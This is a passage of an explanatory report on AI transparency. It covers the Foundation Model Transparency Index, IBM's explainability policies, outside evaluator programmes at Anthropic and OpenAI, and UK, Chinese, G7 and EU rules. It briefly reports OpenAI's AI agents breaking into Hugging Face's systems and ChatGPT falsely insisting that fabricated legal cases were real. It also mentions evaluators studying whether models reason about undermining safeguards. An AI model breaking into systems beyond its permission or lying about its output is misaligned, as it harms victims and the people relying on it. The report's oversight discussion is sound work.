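Even the simplest of these methods can fail if the provider has changed the model. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant in March, the provider replaces the model in May, and the applicant complains in June. The lender can delete the missed payments from her file and submit it again, but the result won't explain the refusal because it will come from the new model. Providers may also serve a compressed copy of a model, which stores its parameters with fewer digits to save computing power. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) grades developers partly on whether they publish a log of changes, a policy for retiring old versions and the compression they use. Without this information, a customer can't be sure that it is still using the model it tested.

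The same customer often can't find out what kind of content the model learned from, or how the supplier tracks problems after release, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The supplier could answer both questions without any advance in research.

### What OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report

OpenAI published a technical report with GPT-4 in March 2023, but chose not to disclose the model's size, its hardware, the computing power used in training, how it had assembled the training data, or its training method. It gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". IBM's *Foundation models* (2024), a paper on the ethics of such models, quotes the passage. OpenAI did not mention any technical difficulty, and there was none, since a developer has to know its model's size to run it.

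According to IBM, many developers see value in transparency but face a dilemma because disclosure can make a model easier to misuse. This safety argument seems stronger for some of the undisclosed details than for others. A detailed training method might help somebody build a similar model without safeguards. The number of parameters would interest a competitor, but it is harder to see how it would help a criminal.

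The facts OpenAI withheld about GPT-4 would not have explained an individual output. Knowing how many parameters a model has does not tell loan applicants why they were refused. The training data would have been more useful, because outsiders could have checked whether it contained questions from the tests GPT-4 did well on. They would have needed the parameters themselves to examine the model's computation, and OpenAI had not published those for GPT-3 either. OpenAI's decision therefore greatly reduced transparency, but outsiders lost little of their previous ability to explain its models.

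### A score for disclosure

Researchers at Stanford and other universities started the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023 to measure how much developers disclose. A company can earn one point for each of 100 indicators. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what went into the model, such as data, labour and energy. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and 36 cover its distribution and use.

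The researchers ask companies to report on their own practices. If a company doesn't, they search for public information, as they did in 2025 for Anthropic and five others. They then score each company and discuss the results with it. Vague statements may earn no points. When asked how it acquired the training data for its o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI wrote that the data included public information from the internet, information from partners, and material from users and human trainers, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*. The answer scored 0; OpenAI did not name the websites or partners, or say how much each kind of data contributed.

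| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 |

Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* says the highest scores in the index's first edition, between 47 and 54, "aren't worth crowing about". All ten companies it covered were opaque about their training data and their models' effects on society.

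Much of the improvement in 2024 came from a change of method. The researchers asked companies to submit reports instead of relying on public information. In these reports, companies disclosed new information that they could evidently have published earlier, on an average of 16.6 indicators. Several, for example, revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used in training.

The drop in 2025 is harder to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators, made several existing ones stricter, and scored some companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which received only 14 points each. The average would therefore probably have fallen even if no company had become more secretive.

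Some companies did become more secretive, however. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37, although part of each drop may be due to the stricter indicators. Of the six companies the Index has scored every time, Meta and OpenAI were the top two in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025.

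Companies that publish their models' parameters can still score poorly. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open models, averaged 30 points. A lender that downloads one of their models may know as little about its training data as a customer of a closed service does.

None of the 100 indicators measures whether a developer can explain an individual output. The closest indicator covers "intermediate tokens", which include the chain of thought. A company could therefore score 100 and still be unable to explain why its model rejected a particular applicant.

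### What IBM said should not be on the market

IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest in the Index's history. It had also once set one of the strictest public standards for explanation. IBM's *Explainability*, an undated guide for designers, quotes the policy "Data Responsibility at IBM", which required companies to be able to explain what went into an algorithm's recommendations. If they couldn't, "their systems shouldn't be on the market".

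The policy probably dates from October 2017, the date beside its name on slides in IBM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018). In IBM's *With Great Technology Comes Great Responsibility*, a post evidently written in 2018, an IBM executive described the policy as recently published.

IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, repeated the demand in stronger terms in January 2018 in *We need a new era of data responsibility* (2018), an article for the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. A company could arguably explain "what went into" a recommendation by listing the data and the main factors, but Rometty wanted companies to explain why their algorithms make the decisions they do.

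CIO Australia's *Unexplainable algos?* reported at the time that Oracle and Amazon Web Services were looking for ways to make their AI explainable, while Google had questioned the value of explainable AI, arguing that people are not very good at explaining their own decisions either. IBM also had a commercial interest in explainable AI. In an undated submission to the UK's competition authority, it promoted Watson OpenScale, which it said "explains outcomes" however customers had built their AI and wherever they ran it.

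By January 2020, IBM was using a narrower test. It suggested that companies keep records of their data so that they could explain decisions with "potentially significant implications for individuals", according to Route Fifty's *IBM calls for AI standards, regulation* (2020). This was almost three years before ChatGPT, so the difficulty of explaining chatbots can't have been the reason for the change.

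IBM kept the narrower test after chatbots became popular. In an April 2023 policy paper, IBM (2023) held that any system on the market that makes significant decisions or recommendations should be able to explain "how and why it arrived at a particular conclusion". The same sentence appears in the principles on IBM's website. On the site's trust and transparency page, IBM still states without qualification that new technology "must be transparent and explainable".

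In its February 2024 paper on foundation models, IBM listed "unexplainable output" as a risk. It classed the risk as "amplified", meaning that earlier AI systems already had the problem and foundation models make it worse. IBM said the models' complex deep-learning designs make their outputs difficult to explain. It warned that users and auditors would find such outputs hard to trust, and that a wrong explanation could lead people to trust a model too much.

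IBM had already limited the duty to explain to significant decisions, so it did not simply lower its standard because of foundation models. In 2024 it acknowledged that these models make the remaining duty harder to meet. Together, the principle and the paper seem to rule out letting a foundation model refuse loans on its own unless someone can explain its refusals, but they allow one to draft emails. Under a literal reading of the 2017 policy, many foundation models should not have been on sale, possibly including those IBM was by then offering to businesses.

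### Test results and system cards

Developers that cannot explain individual outputs can still publish evidence of how a model usually behaves. Suppose a lender runs a model on 10,000 past applications and finds that it agrees with experienced loan officers 97 percent of the time. This is a good reason to think the model is competent. The lender can also expect about 300 disagreements in the next 10,000 applications, but it cannot tell which applicants they will involve or what will cause them.

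Tests can reveal problems that an explanation would hide. Arcuschin and colleagues, for example, found that a formal tone affected loan approvals. But somebody has to think of testing for style, and a provider can't do this for every possible use of its model.

Outsiders also have trouble judging the test results that developers publish. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually report many evaluations but give too little detail for others to repeat them. No company in the 2025 Index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. If a model saw 200 of a test's 1,000 questions in training, and it gets all of those right but only 60 percent of the rest, it scores 68 percent, while a customer with entirely new questions should expect 60 percent.

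Developers often report their tests in a system card, a document released with a new model that describes its abilities, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI treated all three as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and added safeguards for these areas, but judged that none had reached that level in improving AI systems.

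Such ratings are useful to anyone worried that a criminal might use the model to attack a hospital's computers, but a lender can't use them to find out how the model treats a short address history.

The statement about o3 and o4-mini's data that scored 0 in the Index also came from a system card. The developer decides what goes into a card, so even a long one can leave out basic facts.

### Sources that a reader can check

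Many chatbots now add links or quotations to their answers, which makes the answers easier to verify, like the step-by-step solutions that Kirchner and colleagues trained models to write. For example, a model might tell a loan officer that the lender's policy requires refusal after three missed payments, and cite the page. If the policy actually allows four, the officer can find the error by reading the page, without knowing anything about the model's neurons.

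A correct citation can still be unfaithful, because the model might have refused for another reason and then found a rule to support its answer. To test this, the lender could remove the policy from the documents the model can see and run the case again.

The page a model cites may also be unrelated to the training data that shaped its answer. IBM lists the difficulty of tracing an output to the training data behind it as a separate risk, "unreliable attribution of sources", and classifies it as new with foundation models.

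A model can also cite sources that don't exist, so a citation protects readers only if they check it. IBM gives the example of a lawyer who used ChatGPT for research on an aviation injury claim and filed a brief that cited nonexistent cases. When he asked ChatGPT whether the cases were fake, the reply was that they were real and that he could find them in legal databases. He didn't look them up, and the court sanctioned him.

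### From promises to outside inspectors

In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have people inside and outside their companies test new models before release, and to report publicly on the models' abilities, limitations and suitable uses. The companies were offering evidence that their models were safe enough to use, but they did not commit to explaining individual outputs.

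Outside testing is more credible than a company's own report, but the company usually sets the terms. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR access to the finished model, to a version without the usual guardrails, and to the raw chain of thought. It also required METR to sign a non-disclosure agreement and to have OpenAI's communications and legal staff approve the text before publication. METR disclosed these conditions at the top of its post, so readers could at least take them into account.

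Inspectors can still reach conclusions that a company won't like. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic shared unpublished material for the review. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true.

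Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators much deeper access in September 2026, after the public learned that OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted evaluators to be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to work with independent evaluators. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as the other signatories.

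The companies offered less in the negotiations that followed. *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, reports that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports.

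On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the terms of METR's access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the second level see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can remove some information. METR is at the third level, with similar publication rights and access close to that of an employee. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, started at the lowest level.

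OpenAI announced its own programme a month later, on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest team with published details, so that team is the most useful to compare with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
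|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training records, test results and monitoring systems |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Agreed questions, and OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with employees it has not approved |
| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

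Both groups can tell the public how redactions affected their work. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research is also under an unusual restriction that bars it from publishing what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may report the refusal.

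Of the other three assessors, METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Goodfire, where Cammarata works, is analysing what happens inside models while OpenAI trains them. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them.

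These arrangements remove several barriers that ordinary customers face. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's statement that assessors will receive model checkpoints (saved copies from different stages of training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on their task. An assessor could use these materials to investigate why a model misbehaved in a particular incident, which test scores cannot show. Apollo Research will also study whether anyone would notice if a model reasoned about undermining its developers' safeguards.

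But Goodfire will face the same problems inside OpenAI that interpretability researchers face with openly available models. The inspectors are also looking for severe dangers rather than the reasons behind everyday decisions. Their work may make the refused loan applicant somewhat safer, but she won't learn from it why the model refused her.

Some researchers think OpenAI's programme also falls short as a safety inspection. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to have real permission to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages, where staff might mention a problem the assessors hadn't thought of. thezvi welcomes the programme but doesn't think it keeps Altman's promise, and he objects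 that no assessor has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

OpenAI answered that nobody has yet agreed on standards for this kind of inspection and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

### How much of the secrecy was a choice?

Critics argue that companies shouldn't be able to present secrecy as a limit of the technology. The two are easy to confuse, because a customer may get no useful reply whether they ask why a model gave an answer or what data it learned from. A good test is whether anyone inside the company knows the answer. OpenAI knew how large GPT-4 was and how it had trained the model, but it could not simply look up why GPT-4 had chosen one sentence over another.

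The Index provides the best evidence that much of the secrecy is a choice. In 2025, the top three companies averaged 78, the middle seven 36 and the bottom three 15. If technical limits were the main obstacle to disclosure, companies with similar technology should have similar scores. Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's score mostly reflects how much it prioritizes transparency. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes the industry as "withholding key information".

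The companies can reasonably answer part of this criticism. Anthropic says that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. IBM's high score also doesn't prove that OpenAI could disclose as much without losing more than IBM does. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses, which may insist on more information than the public does, and companies that make the leading models may have more valuable secrets to protect.

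Commercial sensitivity is a weaker reason than danger for withholding information about a model, but companies often give both at once, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge either. Inspectors who see the information in private could tell the public whether a company had a good safety reason for withholding it. They will often have to argue with the company about this, because the facts it considers its most valuable secrets can be the same ones that show how risky a model is. The company also chooses its inspectors, and may prefer ones who are easier to work with.

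Researchers can explain only some of what even openly available models do, so full disclosure would not have solved the technical problem. But when companies keep a model's parameters or training data secret, outsiders cannot try the methods that need them.

Wan and colleagues found that the five Frontier Model Forum members in the Index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored near the middle. They suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. They do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the subjects where companies disclose least, and they suggest that governments consider whether to intervene.

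## How did governments change their general AI rules between 2021 and 2023?

Governments were already rewriting their AI rules when the Foundation Model Transparency Index first appeared in October 2023, though not all in the same direction. The UK dropped a suggestion that regulators could ban decisions nobody can explain. The European Parliament voted to require developers to give foundation models "appropriate levels" of interpretability, a requirement the Commission had not proposed in 2021. EU negotiators then left it out of the final law.

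ChatGPT doesn't account for all of these changes. Officials had accepted some limits on explanation before its release, and other changes concerned systems such as credit scorers, which the rules had covered from the start.

### The UK drops a ban it had only suggested

In July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release, the UK's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport set out six draft principles for AI in *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022). One was that AI should be "appropriately transparent and explainable". The department accepted that people could not always explain an AI system's logic intelligibly, but thought that "in most settings this poses no substantial risk". It added that regulators might prohibit unexplainable decisions entirely in some high-risk circumstances, such as a tribunal, where a person has the right to challenge the logic of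 an accusation.

The department already knew about large language models such as GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, both of which it named. It imagined a start-up that used such a model for customer service and hoped to expand into legal, financial and perhaps medical advice. But it attributed the difficulty of explaining AI systems to the way they learn from data and follow patterns that people cannot easily see. This applies equally to a neural network that only scores loans.

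In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the UK government revised its principles in a white paper (a formal statement of policy), *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The paper has five principles, and the one on explanation differs from the earlier version in several ways.

| | July 2022 | March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Where a lack of explanation poses no substantial risk | "Most settings" | "Many settings" |
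| Decisions that nobody can explain | Regulators may prohibit them in some high-risk circumstances | No mention of a prohibition |
| How much explanation to expect | More in some settings, where people may expect it and benefit | Enough for the context and the risk, considering what is "achievable given the state of the art" |
| Comparison with people | None | Some AI decisions may be no harder to explain than human ones |

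Changing "most" to "many" slightly weakened the government's reassurance, since "many" settings could be fewer than half. The other changes made less explanation acceptable. If a regulator judges a system by what is achievable, a provider asked for reasons can answer that no method yet exists for giving them. Under the 2022 wording, a regulator could have replied that the provider should then keep its system out of tribunals.

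The prohibition appears nowhere else in the white paper. The closest passage is in an annex on how regulators might apply the principles. The government expected regulators to set explainability requirements, "particularly of higher risk systems", while balancing the information they needed for enforcement against any loss of robustness. Where a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on somebody, regulators would also have to consider whether to require a justification for that person. A regulator could presumably still set a requirement too strict for an unexplainable system to meet, if its existing powers allowed this.

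Little had changed legally, because neither paper was binding. The earlier paper told regulators that they might ban unexplainable decisions, but asked them to try guidance and voluntary measures first. The government had never banned such decisions itself. Still, a cautious regulator could have cited the earlier wording to support a ban.

The white paper was also firmer in places than its predecessor. It warned that companies supplying and using systems that are not explainable enough may unknowingly break the law, infringe people's rights or cause harm. It said people directly affected by a system should have enough information to enforce their rights. In 2022 the department had listed the "logic and process used" as an example of what regulators could ask companies to disclose, and by 2023 the government expected that regulators would need to ask for it. The changes made little difference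 to a refused loan applicant, since both papers called for high-impact outcomes such as credit scores to be justifiable and neither gave applicants a new right.

The government did not explain why it removed the prohibition. It described the principles as "updated and strengthened" and listed the main changes, such as merging safety with security. It also summarised the views of more than 130 respondents to the 2022 paper under six themes, none of which was explainability. Many businesses had asked for lighter burdens, which may be part of the reason. ChatGPT may also have contributed, but the white paper does not link it to the removal.

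The government discussed foundation models separately. It noted that researchers had reached no consensus on how these models work, what risks they pose or even what they can do. It also noted that their opacity could make it hard to hold anyone accountable for the results. It concluded that regulating them specifically would be "premature" and could stifle innovation, and thought that giving developers too much responsibility for what other companies did with their models would hamper it too.

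The government expected existing regulators to apply the principles in their own fields, but acknowledged that large language models were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit. A financial regulator could ask a lender to justify refusing a loan, but it was much less clear who could ask anything of the company that made the lender's language model. The government proposed to monitor the models and suggested it might track the computing power used to train them, which is easier to measure than data or talent.

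### The United States, China and the G7

The United States changed its position on explanation the least. In January 2023, NIST, the standards institute that wrote the four principles of 2021, published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Congress had ordered the framework in a law that took effect at the start of 2021, so NIST would have written it even without ChatGPT.

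NIST made "explainable and interpretable" one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, but its framework uses the two words differently from most researchers. Explainability concerns how a system works, and interpretability concerns what its output means given the system's purpose. For the lender's scorecard, the table of points would provide explainability. Interpretability might come from a statement that a score of 570 falls below the cut-off because the lender expects too many borrowers with that score to miss repayments.

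NIST recommends, among other outcomes, that organisations explain, validate and document their models and interpret the output in context. It sets no minimum standard, and it warns that organisations may face a trade-off between interpretability and either privacy or predictive accuracy. NIST took a similar position in 2021, when it wrote that some systems need no explanation. The framework mentions foundation models only briefly, as "pre-trained models" that organisations should monitor when they build on them.

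China, by contrast, wrote binding rules specifically for generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft in April 2023. It issued the final Interim Measures with six other government bodies in July, and the measures took effect on 15 August.

| | April 2023 draft | July 2023 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
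| Transparency | Not among the general principles | Providers must take effective measures to improve it, depending on the type of service |
| Information for regulators | Training data, labelling rules, and the underlying algorithms and technology | Training data, labelling rules and the mechanism of the algorithm |
| Unlawful output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Correct the problem, including by further training, with no fixed deadline |

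These rules exist because of foundation models, which are probably also why regulators softened some of them. No developer could guarantee that everything a language model wrote would be true, or that three months of work would stop it from repeating a mistake. The regulators did not weaken the requirements for explanation. Both the April version and the later one required companies to describe their data and algorithms to officials, but not to explain individual outputs.

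The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, began work on generative AI at its summit in Hiroshima in May 2023. On 30 October it published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing the most advanced systems, including foundation models. The code lists eleven actions, such as testing for risks before and after release, reporting incidents, investing in security and developing ways to label AI-generated content.

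The third action comes closest to explanation. Developers should publicly report their systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, clearly enough for deployers and users to interpret a system's output, where relevant, and use it properly. The wording resembles the EU's Article 13 on high-risk systems, but the report here describes the system as a whole. A developer could follow all eleven actions without being able to explain a model's individual outputs.

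### How foundation models entered the EU's draft

The European Commission's 2021 proposal had almost nothing on foundation models. The closest passage was in a recital, which the European Parliament (2024) reprinted alongside the later amendments. There, the Commission listed "pre-trained models" with software, data and network services as things that companies supply to AI providers, and asked those suppliers to cooperate "as appropriate". If a lender's credit scorer ran on another company's language model, the lender or its software supplier would have had all the duties.

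Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that campaigners, including his organisation, the Future of Life Institute, pointed out the gap within months, in a public consultation in August 2021. Slovenia, which then chaired meetings of the member states, suggested in November that general-purpose AI might need separate treatment, and France took up the idea in 2022. In Uuk's view, ChatGPT made the problem "politically impossible to ignore". He helped to shape the provisions on general-purpose AI and is defending the process that produced them, but the dates make it hard to argue that ChatGPT revealed the problem.

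The member states agreed on a joint position in the Council on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they had done nearly all the work before they could see its effects. Under their text, a general-purpose system that somebody might use for a high-risk purpose would have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13's requirement that users be able to interpret the output. The Commission would first adapt the requirements to such systems, taking technical feasibility into account.

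This rule looked demanding because almost any capable language model could assess a loan. But a provider could avoid it by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith. One sentence telling customers not to use the model for credit decisions might have been enough. It is also impossible to know how much of Article 13 the Commission would have kept for these systems.

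### Parliament asks for interpretability

Parliament went further on 14 June 2023, voting 499 to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to its summary of the vote. Its amendments defined a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A new Article 28b listed what providers would have to do before putting any such model on the market, even if they gave it away under an open-source licence.

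The provider would have to design the model to achieve "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (how easily people can correct it), safety and cybersecurity throughout its life. The provider would also have to assess these levels by suitable methods, such as evaluations involving independent experts and extensive testing during development. Other parts of the article covered risks, data, energy use, quality management and registration. The provider would have to give companies that built on the model extensive documentation and intelligible instructions, and keep the documentation for ten years.

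Parliament did not define an appropriate level of interpretability, but it told providers to take the "generally acknowledged state of the art" into account. The state of the art was poor in June 2023, as OpenAI's attempt to label the neurons of GPT-2 had shown a month earlier. A provider could therefore have argued, perhaps successfully, that very little interpretability was appropriate for a model much larger than GPT-2.

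However, the duty applied throughout a model's life and depended on the state of the art, so a provider would have had to do more as methods improved. By 2026, when researchers had become much better at describing neurons, an assessor could have asked why a provider had not tried to do the same. The article would also have required evidence of interpretability, which companies could otherwise choose not to collect.

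Parliament's reasoning was less convincing than its aim. In a recital, it excluded pre-trained models with a narrow range of uses from the definition, "because of their greater interpretability which makes their behaviour less unpredictable". A narrow model has fewer behaviours to test, but its internal workings can be just as hard to interpret as those of a general model. Parliament seems to have assumed that a model with a narrow purpose is also easy to interpret.

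In another recital, Parliament acknowledged that experts in assessing foundation models were scarce and that methods for outside audits were still under development. It therefore accepted developers' own evaluations, with independent evaluators taking part, as a partial substitute. It wanted these evaluations to give developers "sufficient technical understanding and control over the model". Parliament wanted developers to be responsible for understanding their models as well as they reasonably could, but evidently did not believe that anyone could fully explain them.

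Parliament also rewrote the duties for high-risk systems, in both directions.

| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency of the system (Article 13) | Enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately | Enough for providers and users to "reasonably understand the system's functioning" |
| Means of interpreting output (Article 13) | "An appropriate type and degree of transparency" | All technical means available under the generally acknowledged state of the art |
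| Ability to explain decisions (Article 13) | Not mentioned in the instructions for use | Instructions must state how far the system can explain its decisions, where appropriate |
| Knowledge of the person overseeing the system (Article 14) | "Fully understand" its capacities and limitations | "Sufficiently understand" the relevant ones |

The first three changes would have strengthened the lender's position against its supplier. Parliament wanted the lender to understand the system well enough to explain a decision to the applicant, and it also gave the applicant an individual right to an explanation. But a rule that requires every generally acknowledged method can fail when popular methods such as SHAP are unreliable. A provider might have complied by attaching SHAP scores to every refusal, which could have given the applicant the wrong reasons.

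Foundation models can explain Article 28b, but they are a poor explanation for the change from "fully" to "sufficiently". The reworded rule covered every high-risk system, including simple ones, and Parliament's new wording was more realistic for all of them. For example, a loan officer can notice that a scoring system is failing without knowing every limitation it has.

### What the negotiators kept

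Parliament, the Council and the Commission then had to agree on a single text. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes general-purpose AI as one of the most controversial subjects in these talks. France, Germany, Italy and Spain were among the member states that resisted Parliament's stronger emphasis on fundamental rights. The negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023 after a session of about 36 hours.

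France, Germany and Italy had explained their objection to strict rules for foundation models in a joint paper, which Reuters reported on that November. They argued that the risks came from how people applied AI rather than from the technology itself, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards with the information needed to understand how a model works, what it can do and what its limits are. All three governments wanted European companies to be able to compete in AI, and France and Germany each had a prominent start-up developing foundation models.

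Gstrein and colleagues report that Kai Zenner, an adviser to one of Parliament's members, had described the aim as covering the whole chain of companies behind a product. If a developer dealt with a fault such as a language bias early on, every company that later used the model would benefit.

The final Act regulates "general-purpose AI models" and no longer uses the term "foundation model". It defines these models by their "significant generality" and their ability to perform many distinct tasks competently. Their providers' duties changed considerably from one version of the Act to the next.

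| Text | What the model's provider owes | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Cooperation with customers, as appropriate | None required of the model |
| Council, December 2022 | An adapted version of the high-risk requirements, unless it rules out high-risk uses | Output that users can interpret, subject to adaptation |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Duties for every foundation model | "Appropriate levels", which the provider must assess |
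| Final Act, agreed December 2023 | Documentation, copyright policy and training summary, with extra duties for the most capable models | None required of the model |

Article 53 sets out the general duties of providers. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used in training. They must also give companies that build on their models enough information to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of those models. Providers of open-source models don't have to keep the technical documentation or give companies this information, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning it could cause large-scale harm.

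Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

Neither article mentions interpretability or explainability. The closest remaining requirement to Parliament's clause is the duty to evaluate, but that applies only to the most capable models and concerns risk. A provider can meet it by observing what a model does, without knowing how the model works. The word "explainability" remains in the Act's recitals, one of which counts it as part of transparency, but recitals do not create duties of their own.

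In some respects, the final rules still require more than companies volunteered in 2023. The documentation must include a model's architecture and number of parameters, and authorities must be able to see how the provider trained it. OpenAI withheld all of this from the public when it released GPT-4. Under the Act, a company can no longer withhold these facts from the regulator as competitive secrets, though it does not have to publish them.

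It is uncertain why the interpretability requirement disappeared. Uuk does not mention it in his history of the rules, and the three governments used their paper to oppose binding rules for foundation models in general, not interpretability in particular. Negotiators may have thought the requirement too vague to enforce or too hard to meet, or they may have traded it away as one of many concessions during a long night of talks. The technical limits were real, but the state-of-the-art clause had already allowed for them, so they are unlikely to have been the only reason.

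For high-risk systems, the negotiators largely went back to the Commission's version. Article 13 of the final EU AI Act again requires enough transparency for the deployer to interpret the output, and it drops Parliament's reference to all available technical means. It keeps a weaker form of another Parliament addition, requiring the instructions for use to describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. If a system has no such ability, its provider may therefore have nothing to describe. The negotiators also changed the wording on human oversight again, so that overseers must "properly understand" the relevant capacities and limitations.

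The duty to make a high-risk system interpretable had hardly changed since 2021. It does not depend on the kind of model the system uses, so a credit scorer built on a language model has to meet the same requirement as one built on a decision tree.

### The EU's rules in 2026

The Act left the details of the general-purpose rules to a code of practice. Nearly a thousand stakeholders took part in the drafting, according to Uuk, and the Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary but gives providers a recognised way to show that they comply. More than twenty have signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

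The code's transparency chapter is about documentation. The safety chapter, which applies to models with systemic risk, comes closer to interpretability. Its examples of measures that could make a model safer include emerging techniques for "achieving transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning", but a signatory with other adequate safeguards need not use them. Their purpose also differs from Parliament's, since they are meant to help developers catch a dangerous model, not to help a lender or applicant understand an ordinary answer.

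The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce a risk, remove a model from the market, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

The Commission's power to evaluate models could matter most for explanation. It can request access to a model through the model's online interface or by other technical means, including the source code. With enough access, its experts could try methods that paying customers cannot use, such as switching neurons off. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, had more than 125 staff in July 2026 and could also call on a panel of 60 independent scientists. But these experts are limited to existing methods, and their job is to check compliance and investigate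 systemic risks, not to settle disputes about single outputs.

The Act's rules for models came into force on schedule, but the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 13. Gstrein and colleagues, writing in 2024, gave 2 August 2026 as the date when the Act would apply in full.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
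| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices |

For credit scoring, this is a delay of 16 months. When the Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, it cited the late arrival of the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. Without them, providers still had no agreed definition of "sufficiently transparent". The Commission also wanted to reduce the cost of regulation for European businesses. Foundation models were not the main reason for the delay.

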